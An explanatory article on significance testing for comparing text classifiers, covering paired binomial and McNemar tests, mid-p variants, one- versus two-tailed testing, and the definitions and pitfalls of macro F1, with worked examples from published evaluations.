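# Binomial tests on accuracy and randomisation tests on macro F1 for comparing text classifiers

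## Two classifiers, one test set and what a significance test asks

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "abusive" or "not abusive". To find out whether a new classifier beats an existing one, researchers usually run both on the same collection of texts, which people have already labelled correctly, and compare the scores. The scores nearly always differ a little. A significance test helps to judge whether a difference of that size could easily come from chance in which texts were collected. In language processing, researchers often use a two-tailed binomial test for accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly, and a randomisation test for macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight.

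*SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019), a competition in spotting offensive language, used a typical collection of 14,100 English tweets. Two people labelled each tweet, a third labelled it if they disagreed, and the majority decided. The organisers set aside 13,240 tweets for training and 860 as the labelled test set, which contains 240 offensive tweets. A program that called every test tweet inoffensive would reach 72% accuracy without detecting any offensive ones, which is one reason researchers also report macro F1.

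Many text classifiers start from a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of the task, which can raise accuracy substantially. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), fine-tuning on human labels raised the accuracy of the small model Llama3.2-1B from 64.5% to 75.9% on a set of abusive and non-abusive texts.

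Suppose a team uses model A to flag offensive tweets and has fine-tuned model B to replace it. On the 860 test tweets, A gets 688 right (80.0%) and B gets 705 right (82.0%). These figures are invented, but gaps of this size are common. Should the team believe that B is better?

### Why a score varies with the sample

If the team cared only about these 860 tweets, it would not need a significance test, because B labelled 17 more of them correctly. Kotawala (2026) makes this point about language-model benchmarks generally in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. A test makes sense only if the items are a sample from a wider population, here the tweets that B will label once it is in use.

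Samples differ from their populations, sometimes by a lot. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) randomly splits a data set of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. The 50 flowers in his test portion include 12 of one species, 22 of another and 16 of the third. A classifier that is better at recognising the second species than the other two would look more accurate on that portion than it is.

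The chance variation in accuracy has a simple formula. If a model is right on a share *p* of the population, and the *n* test items are independent random draws, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the score and *p*) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 860, that is 1.4 percentage points, and about 95% of such test sets would give a score within 2.7 points of *p*. A's 80.0% could easily have been 78% or 82%. With 100 items, the standard error is 4 points. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, scored their prompted language models on 100 messages to save money, and considered that enough for comparing methods. That many messages may be enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but hardly enough to detect a gap of three.

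The formula accounts only for chance in which tweets were sampled. If next year's tweets use different slang, or the team moves the classifier to gaming chat, the population has changed, and no calculation on the old 860 tweets can correct for that.

### Paired data

Because A and B labelled the same tweets, each tweet supplies a pair of results. There are four possible pairs, and the whole comparison of accuracy fits into a table of counts:

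| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 654 | 34 |
| **A wrong** | 51 | 121 |

The 654 tweets that both models get right add equally to both scores, and the 121 that both get wrong add to neither. The gap comes entirely from the other 85, the discordant items, which only one model labels correctly. One model gets 51 of these right and the other gets 34, a difference of 17.

Computing a separate standard error for each classifier ignores this structure and makes the comparison look more uncertain than it is. Some tweets are easy for nearly any classifier and some are hard for all of them, so a test set with an unusual number of hard tweets lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and the covariance is large when the two models succeed on mostly the same items. *A Review of and Best Practices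 for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) recommends paired tests because they remove the variation that comes from some items being harder than others.

Pairing the models' results on each text can change the outcome of a significance test. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) had 19 models choose the right medical specialty for 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Gemini got 493 right and Grok 482. The 95% confidence intervals around their accuracies overlap (87.5 to 92.5% and 85.3 to 90.7%), and an unpaired test, which treats the scores as coming from two separate samples, gives a p-value of about 0.28. But there were only 23 texts that one model got right and the other got wrong, and Gemini was right on 17 of them. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.035, though this is no longer significant once Ali and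 colleagues correct for having run four tests. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test needed fewer items than an unpaired one to detect the same gap, by a median factor of 2.15.

Pairing requires only that both models label the same items and that the researcher keep each model's label for each item. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen report 80.8% for a simple classifier on 654 messages and 91.0% for GPT-4 on a subset of 100. These figures are not paired, and pairing them would require the simple classifier's results on the same 100 messages.

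### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

The null hypothesis is the assumption of no difference, which here means that A and B have the same accuracy on the population. A discordant tweet is then equally likely to favour either model. We make this assumption, whether or not we believe it, because it lets us calculate the exact probability of each possible split of the discordant tweets between A and B.

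The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For a split of 51 to 34, the paired binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.08 (the next section shows the calculation). So if A and B were equally accurate and disagreed on 85 tweets, about eight test sets in a hundred would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction.

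Researchers reject the null hypothesis and call a difference significant if the p-value is below a significance level, which they should fix in advance. In language processing this level is usually 0.05 or 0.01, according to *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents a toolkit for such comparisons. Williams describes it as the highest false positive rate that the researcher will accept. A false positive (type I error) is a significant result when there is no real difference, and a false negative (type II error) is a real difference that the test misses. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. Lowering the significance level reduces false positives but also reduces power on the same test set.

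Power is easy to forget because it does not appear in the test's output. Suppose B really is 2 points more accurate than A, and exactly one of them is right on a tenth of all tweets. With 860 test tweets and a level of 0.05, the team would get a significant result somewhat less than half the time. The team therefore cannot conclude from a p-value of 0.08 that B is no better, since a modest real improvement would often produce such a result.

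The same caution applies to one of Ali and colleagues' conclusions. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that needs much less computation, got 31 texts right that the fine-tuned model XLM-RoBERTa got wrong, while XLM-RoBERTa got 38 right that the support vector machine got wrong. The p-value is 0.47. They correctly call the two statistically indistinguishable, but they also call the support vector machine a "statistically defensible" alternative. A rough 95% interval for XLM-RoBERTa's lead runs from −1.7 to +4.3 points, so the test does not rule out a 4-point lead, which might justify the extra computation for some users.

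### One tail or two

The 0.08 above is a two-tailed p-value, which counts both splits of 51 or more in favour of B and equally lopsided splits in favour of A. A one-tailed test counts only splits in the direction that the researcher names beforehand. If the team names B, the p-value is half as large, about 0.04, and the same split of the 85 tweets is significant at 0.05.

A one-tailed test can be reasonable. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the null hypothesis that the algorithm researchers hope is better is actually equal to or worse than the other. If the team would keep A in either case, it doesn't need a test that tells the two cases apart, and a one-tailed test has more power to detect an improvement than a two-tailed test.

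A two-tailed test is the sensible default, because new models are often worse. When Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen added five worked examples to the prompt for GPT-3.5, its accuracy on their 100 messages fell from 79% to 67%. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* reports a similar case from fine-tuning, where replacing human labels with machine-made ones raised accuracy by 9.3 points on one data set and lowered it by 5.4 on another. A one-tailed test in favour of the new method cannot detect such losses. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026), which proposes a way for language models to exchange information without text, uses this kind of test to compare its method with an earlier one. The smallest version of the new method scores lower on all four benchmarks. On the second-largest benchmark, which has 5,632 questions, it is behind by 4.2 points, or nearly 240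 questions, but the one-tailed result is "not significant", as it would be for a tie.

Another worry with a one-tailed test is that the researcher may choose the winning direction after seeing the scores. This halves the p-value every time, so a nominal 5% false positive rate is really 10%. Readers can seldom check when the researcher chose the direction. Williams uses two-tailed tests because the true difference may lie on either side of zero, and *MameLoshnLM* (2026), on a language model for Yiddish, also uses two tails in its paired tests.

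### What a p-value leaves out

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the two models do not differ, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the new model is better with a probability of 97%. Misreadings of p-values are widespread. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 55 language-processing researchers, 86% of whom were at least fairly confident that they could interpret p-values. One question described a classifier that improved from 38% to 45%, significant at 0.01. The correct reading was that a margin of 7 points has a probability of at most 0.01 if the two classifiers are inherently equal, but the most popular answer was that the improved version would win again in 99% of repetitions.

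An example shows why the two readings differ. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 changes to its classifier, of which 10 really help and 90 do nothing, and tests each at the 0.05 level with a power of 50%. It will see about 5 genuine wins. About 4.5 of the 90 useless changes will also be significant, and half of those will look like improvements, so roughly 2 of every 7 apparent wins are false. If only 2 of the 100 changes help, false wins outnumber genuine ones by more than two to one, even though the significance level is the same.

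Finding the probability that B is better requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts with how plausible various differences were before the data came in and then updates on the data. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues did this for two question-answering systems with accuracies of 72.4% and 68.9% on 2,376 questions. A one-tailed test that treated the two sets of answers as independent gave a p-value of 0.0037. Assuming beforehand that every accuracy was equally likely, they put the probability that the first system is better at 0.996. This is close to 1 − 0.0037 because the starting assumption was flat and the sample was large. A more sceptical starting assumption would lower the probability without changing the p-value.

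A p-value also does not give the size of the advantage, as three comparisons with nearly the same p-value show. The first is between Gemini and Grok. The second, from Williams, is between a graph neural network and a large language model at distinguishing natural sentences that mix Danish and English from altered ones. The third, from Kotawala, is between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the HellaSwag benchmark.

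| Comparison | Test items | Gap in accuracy (points) | Two-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Grok | 546 | 2.0 | 0.035 |
| Graph network and language model | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.045 |
| gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B | 10,042 | 0.46 | 0.049 |

The largest gap is more than eight times the smallest. With enough items, almost any difference becomes significant, even one too small to be useful. The last row also shows why the 0.05 threshold deserves little weight. An exact version of the same test gives 0.054, so whether the difference counts as significant depends on which formula the researcher picked. Reporting the gap with an interval is more informative. For A and B, the gap is 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 4.1.

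### Checkpoints and recipes

A and B are checkpoints, meaning trained models with their weights fixed, and everything above concerns checkpoints. Research papers usually want to make a broader claim about the recipe, meaning the base model, data, settings and training method that produced the checkpoint. That claim needs different evidence, because the same recipe yields a different checkpoint with each new random seed. *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions in Food-safety Regulations* (2025) notes that repeated fine-tuning under identical conditions can give different accuracies on the same test set. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) describe their paired tests on image classifiers as tests "between trained models, rather than tests between architectures", since they had not measured how much retraining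 would change the results. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make the same distinction between an "artifact" and the "procedure" behind it, and they trained the language model BERT 25 times so that others could study the procedure. For the team with the tweets, a paired test on A and B can support a decision to put B into service. To recommend B's recipe to others, the team needs several checkpoints from each recipe.

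## Binomial tests on accuracy

A binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a series of independent trials with the same chance of success, such as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. A classifier's results on a test set are also a series of successes and failures. Researchers use the name "binomial test" for at least three ways of testing accuracy. One compares a single model with a fixed rate, such as chance. Another compares two models as though each had its own test set. A third, the paired binomial test, compares two models using only the discordant items, which one model classifies correctly and the other does not.

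The fixed-rate test and the paired test can give p-values that differ by a factor of several hundred for the same two scores, so readers need to know which one a paper used. The two are easy to confuse in software because the binomtest function in the Python library SciPy runs either one, depending on which numbers the user enters.

### One model against a fixed rate

The null hypothesis of the fixed-rate test is that the model's accuracy on the population equals some rate *p*₀, which the researcher knows in advance. If so, the probability that the model gets exactly *x* of *n* items right is

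C(*n*, *x*) × *p*₀^*x* × (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* − *x*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* items from *n*. Adding this up for the observed *x* and every more extreme count gives the one-tailed p-value. If *p*₀ is one half, the distribution is symmetric and doubling gives the two-tailed value. For other rates the two tails have different shapes, and programs differ slightly in how they combine them.

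This test suits the question of whether a model does better than guessing. *Statistical uncertainty in NLP* (O'Connor, 2023) separates this from the question of whether two classifiers differ. The Yiddish benchmark in *MameLoshnLM* includes 625 commonsense questions with two options each, so guessing would get about 50% right. The Yiddish model scores 47.1%, which gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.15, and the best of the five other models scores 50.3%. There is no sign that either can do the task. Gemma-2 9B scores 14.2%, which is far too low for guessing, probably because many of its free-text answers matched neither option.

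The accuracy of a majority-class baseline varies with the test sample, so it is not a fixed rate. For example, labelling every tweet inoffensive is correct for 620 of the 860 tweets in the SemEval test set. Since we know the baseline's label for every tweet, we can treat it as a second classifier and use the paired test.

A more common mistake is to use a published score as *p*₀. The binomial test assumes that *p*₀ is known exactly, but if an earlier paper reports 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, that figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

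### Two models as independent samples

Here the null hypothesis is that both models have the same accuracy on the population, and the calculation assumes that their scores vary independently. With *n* items per model and an average accuracy of *p̄*, the test statistic is

*z* = (accuracy of new model − accuracy of old model) / √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*).

Values of *z* beyond ±1.96 are significant at 0.05. The test assumes independent samples, so it is reasonable if each model labelled its own random sample from the same population. This assumption is false when the models are compared on a shared test set.

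### The paired binomial test

Let *b* be the number of items that only the new model gets right, and *c* the number that only the old model gets right. The gap in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Under the null hypothesis that the models are equally accurate on the population, each discordant item is like the toss of a fair coin, and *b* has a binomial distribution with *b* + *c* trials and a probability of one half. Writing *k* for the smaller of *b* and *c*, the two-tailed p-value is

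*p* = 2 × [C(*b* + *c*, 0) + C(*b* + *c*, 1) + … + C(*b* + *c*, *k*)] / 2^(*b* + *c*),

or 1 if *b* and *c* are equal. For models A and B and their 85 discordant tweets, the probability of 34 or fewer heads in 85 tosses is 0.041, and doubling it gives the 0.08 quoted earlier.

An item is discordant when exactly one of the two models labels it correctly. *On Comparing Classifiers* (Salzberg, 1997) instead counts the examples on which two algorithms "produce different output". The two definitions agree when there are only two classes, but with more classes the models can give an item different wrong labels, and such an item does not affect the difference in accuracy.

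Papers should print *b* and *c* so that readers can redo the test and check other figures. *MameLoshnLM* does so when it compares its model with Llama 3.1 8B at reducing Yiddish words to their dictionary forms. On one group of participles, the split is 110 to 2. The difference of 108 out of 236 words is 45.8 points, which matches the reported accuracies. On Hebrew-origin plurals, the split is 12 to 0. The paper lists 53 words in this group, which would make the gap 22.6 points, but the reported accuracies are 27.9 points apart. Both accuracies fit a total of 43 words, so the paper probably left ten words out of the scoring. The p-value is about 0.0005 either way, since it depends only on the 12 and the 0.

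The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, found a paired test of this kind most suitable for recognising isolated words, and proposed a different one for connected speech, where one error can lead to another. Some of the Yiddish results raise the same concern. The 291 declined articles in the test are repetitions of three word forms, and a model that has not learned one of these forms is likely to get it wrong repeatedly. The split there is 55 to 18, but those 73 words carry less information than 73 independent tosses.

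### Four p-values for the same two scores

Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 items right and a new one gets 830. The gap is 30 items whichever test is used, but the tests are based on different assumptions about how far the gap would differ from zero by chance if the models were equally accurate.

| Test | Typical chance variation in the gap (items) | Gap divided by variation | Two-tailed p-value |
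|---|---|---|---|
| 80% as a known constant | 12.6 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Independent samples | 17.4 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Paired, split 45 to 15 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 0.0001 |
| Paired, split 130 to 100 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 0.06 |

If 80% is treated as a constant, only the new model's score can vary, and the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores is √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 12.6 items. If the scores come from independent samples, their variances add up and the standard deviation rises to 17.4 items. In the paired test, each discordant item moves the gap up or down by one, so the standard deviation is the square root of the number of discordant items, which is 7.7 for 60 discordant items and 15.2 for 230.

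The independent-samples test in effect assumes a number of discordant items. If the two models' successes were independent, the expected share would be 0.80 × 0.17 + 0.20 × 0.83 = 0.302, or 302 items, which gives the lead a standard deviation of about √302 = 17.4 items when the models are equally accurate. Two models that succeed on mostly the same items have fewer discordant items. If there are only 60, a lead of 30 means the new model is right on three out of four of them, which would be very unlikely by chance. If there are 230, the same lead is a split of 57% to 43%, which is much more likely to occur by chance.

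The accuracies alone therefore don't determine whether the difference is significant. At one extreme, the new model correctly classifies everything the old one does and 30 more items, and the p-value is about two in a billion. At the other extreme, every item is classified correctly by at least one model, the split is 200 to 170, and the p-value is 0.13. When GPT-3.5 fell from 79 to 67 correct out of 100 after Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen added examples to its prompt, the paired p-value could have been anything from 0.0005 to about 0.13, and a reader would need both sets of labels to calculate it.

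### A calculation by hand

With few discordant items, the paired test can be done by hand. Suppose two models have ten discordant items, and one model is right on nine of them. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. One of these has no heads and ten have exactly one head, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided in one direction is 11/1,024. Doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 22/1,024, or about 0.021.

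This calculation does not use the size of the test set. A 9 to 1 split gives the same p-value on 100 items, where the gap in accuracy is 8 points, as on 10,000 items, where it is 0.08 points. Salzberg considers this a weakness, because if two algorithms agree on nearly everything, that is some reason to think they are doing the same thing, however their disagreements split. That is a fair point about the size of the difference, but it does not bear on which model is more accurate.

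With fewer than six discordant items, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. If all five of five discordant items favour the same model, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six out of six, it is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven or eight discordant items, the result is significant only if they all favour the same model. With nine, it is still significant if one item favours the other model. This limit matters when test sets are small and models are strong. For example, two classifiers that each make two errors on 100 items have at most four discordant items, so the difference between them cannot be significant.

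### McNemar's chi-squared form

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published an approximate version of the paired test in 1947, when long binomial sums were tedious to compute. If the null hypothesis holds, *b* − *c* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). Dividing one by the other and squaring gives

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which has approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if there are enough discordant items. Values above 3.84 are significant at 0.05. For the 9 to 1 split, χ² is 64/10 = 6.4 and the p-value is 0.011, about half the exact one.

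The approximation replaces a distribution of separate steps with a smooth curve. For a fixed number of discordant items, *b* − *c* moves in steps of two, because an item that goes to one model no longer goes to the other. Allen Edwards proposed a continuity correction in 1948 that takes half a step off the difference:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

This brings the p-value close to that of the exact test. For 9 to 1 it gives 4.9 and a p-value of 0.027.

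A fourth version, the mid-p test, modifies the exact test by counting only half the probability of the observed split, plus the full probability of more extreme ones. Its two-tailed p-value is the exact two-tailed p-value minus C(*b* + *c*, *k*)/2^(*b* + *c*). For a 9 to 1 split, this gives 22/1,024 − 10/1,024 = 12/1,024, or 0.012.

The next table compares the four versions. The 7 to 1 and 16 to 6 splits are examples from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), which takes them from medical studies of 21 children and 161 cancer patients.

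| Split | Exact | Chi-squared, corrected | Mid-p | Chi-squared, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0.034 |
| 16 to 6 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| 51 to 34 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| 130 to 100 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The exact and corrected tests give similar p-values, as do the mid-p and uncorrected tests. In three of the five rows, the result is significant at 0.05 under only one of these pairs. The gap between the pairs narrows slowly as the number of discordant items grows. It explains why the comparison of gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B in the previous section has two p-values, 0.049 and 0.054, even with more than 500 discordant items.

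### The argument for mid-p

Older advice was to use the exact test for small samples and the chi-squared form for large ones. Fagerland and colleagues argue against using the exact test at all because it is conservative, meaning that its real false positive rate is lower than the level the researcher has set.

The exact binomial test can produce fewer false positives than the chosen significance level allows because its p-values move in steps. With ten discordant items, an 8 to 2 split has an exact p-value of 0.109 and a 9 to 1 split has one of 0.021, with no possible value in between. A researcher who rejects below 0.05 will therefore reject only for splits of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, which equally accurate models produce 2.1% of the time. This false positive rate is less than half the intended 5%, and the test misses more real differences as a result. With 85 discordant items, the least lopsided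 significant split is 53 to 32, and the false positive rate is 3.0%. With 230, the split is 131 to 99, and the rate is 4.1%.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated false positive rates at the 5% level for 9,595 scenarios, which combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 success rates and five degrees of association between the paired outcomes. They went through every possible table of results in each scenario, so their rates contain no simulation error. The exact test's rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, and was often half the nominal level or lower. The corrected chi-squared test was even more conservative. The uncorrected test exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.37%. The mid-p test did not exceed 5% in any scenario.

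They also tried an exact unconditional test, which considers all the pairs, not just the discordant ones. It did about as well as mid-p, which takes one line in a spreadsheet, but it is much harder to compute, and at the time only one commercial program offered it. They recommend either of these tests for any situation, and the uncorrected chi-squared test for researchers who can accept small but frequent excesses over 5%. *Recommended tests and confidence intervals for paired binomial proportions* (2014), by the same three statisticians, reviews 24 methods and again puts the mid-p and uncorrected tests among the best.

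The evidence for mid-p is good, but it is not proof. If there are five discordant items and all of them favour one model, the mid-p value is 0.031, yet with equally accurate models all five would favour the same model 6.25% of the time. The overall false positive rate stays below 5% because the number of discordant items varies between samples, and the test rejects less often at other numbers. The exact test keeps its rate at or below 5% for every number of discordant items, and some researchers may want that guarantee.

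The scenarios also stop at 100 pairs, far fewer than most language-processing test sets contain. With several hundred discordant items, the exact test loses little power, and the advice never to use it seems too strong. With a few dozen or fewer, mid-p is the better default. In either case the researcher should choose the version before seeing the counts, because the two can disagree. For a split of 130 to 100, mid-p gives a significant result at the 5% level and the exact test does not.

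### How the test came to classifiers

Machine-learning researchers usually trace their use of McNemar's test to Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), but Gillick and Cox had proposed it for speech recognisers in 1989. In 1997, Salzberg recommended the two-tailed binomial test on discordant items and noted that McNemar's test was nearly identical. He objected to the common use of t tests that treat results on a shared data set as independent.

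Marcus (1989), in *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, tried to improve on McNemar's test by using the probability that each recogniser gave to the correct answer, which McNemar's test ignores. On more than 2,000 speech sounds, his tests were more likely to find a significant difference. However, they don't compare accuracy, because a model can give the correct class a higher probability without getting any more items right.

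Dietterich measured by experiment how often five tests report a difference between learning algorithms that are equally good. In his simulations, the two algorithms had the same overall error rate, but each made most of its errors on a different half of the population. Any test set with slightly too many items from one half therefore favours one of the algorithms. The independent-samples test gave too many false positives here, so ignoring the pairing can make a test too lenient as well as too cautious. When two models fail on different items, they have more discordant items than they would if their errors were independent, and the accuracy gap varies more than the test allows for.

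Dietterich illustrates the difference with two tables of results that have the same gap in error rates. The first has many discordant items, split almost evenly between the classifiers, and the second has few, nearly all favouring the same classifier. The independent-samples test rejects the null hypothesis for both tables, while McNemar's test rejects it only for the second.

A t test on repeated random splits of the data into training and test sets performed worst, although it was then the most popular method in machine learning. Because the test sets overlap, an accidental imbalance in the data recurs, and more repetitions raise the false positive rate. Dietterich concluded that nobody should use the test.

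He then used real data to compare a decision-tree program with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. On each of three tasks, he impaired the better classifier until their average accuracies matched. A t test on cross-validation results, where each part of the data serves once as the test set, gave too many false positives. The false positive rate of McNemar's test never exceeded the 5% target in any of his experiments. This may be partly because his formula includes the continuity correction, which makes the test conservative.

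For algorithms that can be run only once, Dietterich found McNemar's test to be the only one of the five with an acceptable false positive rate. For algorithms that can be run ten times, he preferred a test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, which trains on each half of the data in turn and tests on the other half. This test was slightly more powerful, and it directly measures the variation due to the choice of training data.

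Dietterich made this recommendation for deciding which of two learning algorithms is better, which is a question about recipes in the terms used here. McNemar's test uses one checkpoint from each algorithm, so he advised it only where the researcher believes that the training data and the random choices in training make little difference. He recommended the test without that condition for choosing between two finished classifiers with a separate test set. He called his conclusions about comparing algorithms tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three data sets.

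## What macro F1 measures and why a binomial test does not fit it

The paired binomial test works for accuracy because every item has the same weight. A model that corrects one error and makes a new one has the same accuracy as before, whichever items are involved. Macro F1 instead gives each class the same weight, so a correct label in a rare class can raise the score far more than one in a common class.

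### From precision and recall to macro F1

Take one class, such as offensive tweets. The true positives (TP) are the offensive tweets that the model labels offensive. The false positives (FP) are the inoffensive tweets that it labels offensive, and the false negatives (FN) are the offensive tweets that it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of the model's "offensive" labels that are right, and recall is the share of offensive tweets that it finds. It is easy to get a high score on one of them alone. A program that labels all 860 SemEval test tweets offensive has a recall of 100% and a precision of 28%. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays closer to the lower one:

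F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For this program it is 0.44, while the ordinary average would be 0.64.

F1 leaves out true negatives, so the two classes in a binary task can have very different F1 scores. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 items, 50 of them in the rare class. The same predictions have an F1 of 0.727 for the rare class and 0.984 for the common one.

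Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all *K* classes:

macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_*K*) / *K*.

Micro F1 applies the F1 formula once, to the true positives, false positives and false negatives summed over all classes. If every item has exactly one label, each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy and the paired binomial test can be used. Weighted F1 averages the class F1 scores in proportion to class size, which usually keeps it near accuracy. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, with classes of 800, 150 and 50 items, micro F1 is 0.890, weighted F1 is 0.888 and macro F1 is 0.707.

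Macro F1 can reveal that a classifier ignores a rare class, even when its accuracy is high. Suppose 95 of 100 items belong to one class and a classifier always predicts that class. Its accuracy is 95%, but its macro F1 is about 0.49, the average of an F1 of 190/195, or 0.974, for the common class and 0 for the rare class.

Macro F1 depends on how common each class is, because precision does, as Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Papers often say that macro F1 treats all classes equally, but this is therefore only partly true. A model that finds 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives has an F1 of 0.84 for the positive class if half the items are positive, and 0.59 if a tenth are. The second score is lower because a larger share of the model's positive labels is wrong, although the model is just as good at recognising each class.

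### Classes with no predictions or no items

In the 95 to 5 example, the program never predicts the rare class, so its precision there is 0/0. F1 computed from counts is still defined, at 0/(0 + 0 + 5) = 0. A script that treated the F1 for that class as undefined and left it out of the average would report a macro F1 of 0.974 instead of 0.49.

If a class has no predictions and no items in the test set, its F1 is 0/0, and the value it receives depends on convention. This can easily happen with rare classes and small test sets. A common Python function, scikit-learn's `f1_score`, replaces undefined values with 0 by default and has an option to leave them out of the average. *Learning to Weight for Text Classification* (2019) uses 1, on the grounds that the classifier has correctly rejected every item. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with one absent class, macro F1 is 0.667 when averaged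 over two classes and 0.444 when averaged over three. Scoring the absent class as 1 would give 0.778.

The convention can also change which model scores higher. If the software builds its list of classes from the labels and predictions it finds, a model that never predicts the absent class has its F1 averaged over two classes. A second model that predicts the class once has its F1 averaged over three, with a zero for the third, so one error lowers its score by about a third. Researchers can avoid this by fixing one list of classes in advance for both models.

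### Two formulas with the same name

Some papers calculate macro F1 differently. They average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, and take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

F1 of means = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall).

Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that this version is never lower than the mean of the class F1 scores and can exceed it by up to 0.5. The two are equal when precision equals recall in every class. They differ most when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse, which happens when a model strongly favours one label.

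In an extreme example, two classes have 100 correct predictions each, and there are 10,000 errors. If the errors split evenly between the two directions, the mean of the class F1 scores and the F1 of the mean precision and mean recall are both 0.02. If all the errors go in one direction, one class has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, and the other has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1. The mean of the class F1 scores is still 0.02, but the F1 of the means is 0.505.

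Opitz and Burst also generated 1,000 random data sets with a 95 to 5 split and guessed the labels at random. The mean of class F1 scores reached at most about 0.41, while the F1 of means reached about 0.56. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.69, so the two scores often ordered the data sets differently. With less extreme classifiers and class sizes, the gap in their simulations was at most about 2 points, which is still as large as many improvements that papers report.

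The choice of formula can change real rankings too. Opitz lists the scores of the top eight systems in a 2017 SemEval competition on the sentiment of tweets. One of the two joint winners has a mean class F1 of 65.4, below the 66.0 of the system in fifth place. By the F1 of means, the winner is ahead by 66.8 to 66.1. (The organisers ranked the systems by mean recall.)

Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz found that fewer than a quarter of 42 overview papers from recent SemEval classification tasks gave a formula for their metric. One team in a 2023 task reported developing its system without knowing that the organisers used the other macro F1. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of class F1 scores because it is less sensitive to how errors are split between false positives and false negatives. Undefined values also distort it less. If software sets an undefined precision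 to 1, the program that always predicts the common class gets 0.66 by the F1 of means, but still 0.49 by the mean of class scores.

### What one corrected prediction is worth

Accuracy is a mean of item scores: each item contributes 1 or 0, and the total is divided by *n*. One corrected prediction always adds 1/*n*. For F1, the effect depends on the class. Let *D* be the number of items in a class plus the number of times the model predicts that class. Since *D* equals 2TP + FP + FN, F1 is 2TP/*D*. When the model recovers a missed item, TP and *D* both rise by 1, and the F1 of that class rises by

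(2 − F1) / (*D* + 1).

Suppose a class has 10 items, and the model predicts that class 10 times and is right 6 times. Its F1 is 12/20, or 0.600. If the model also correctly labels one of the items it missed, F1 rises to 14/21, or 0.667, a gain of 6.7 points. In a class of 1,000 items with 1,000 predictions, 600 of them right, the same correction raises F1 from 1,200/2,000 to 1,202/2,001, a gain of 0.07 points. If both classes enter the same macro average, the gain in the small class raises that average about 95 times as much as the gain in the large class.

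The correction also raises the F1 of the class that the model had wrongly predicted, because that class loses a false positive. The gain is F1/(*D* − 1), using that class's own F1 and *D*. Macro F1 rises by the sum of the two gains divided by *K*, so the increase depends on the item's true class, its previous wrong label, and the model's other predictions in those two classes. A second correction of the same kind adds less than the first. In the class of 10, the first recovered item adds 6.7 points and the second adds 6.1.

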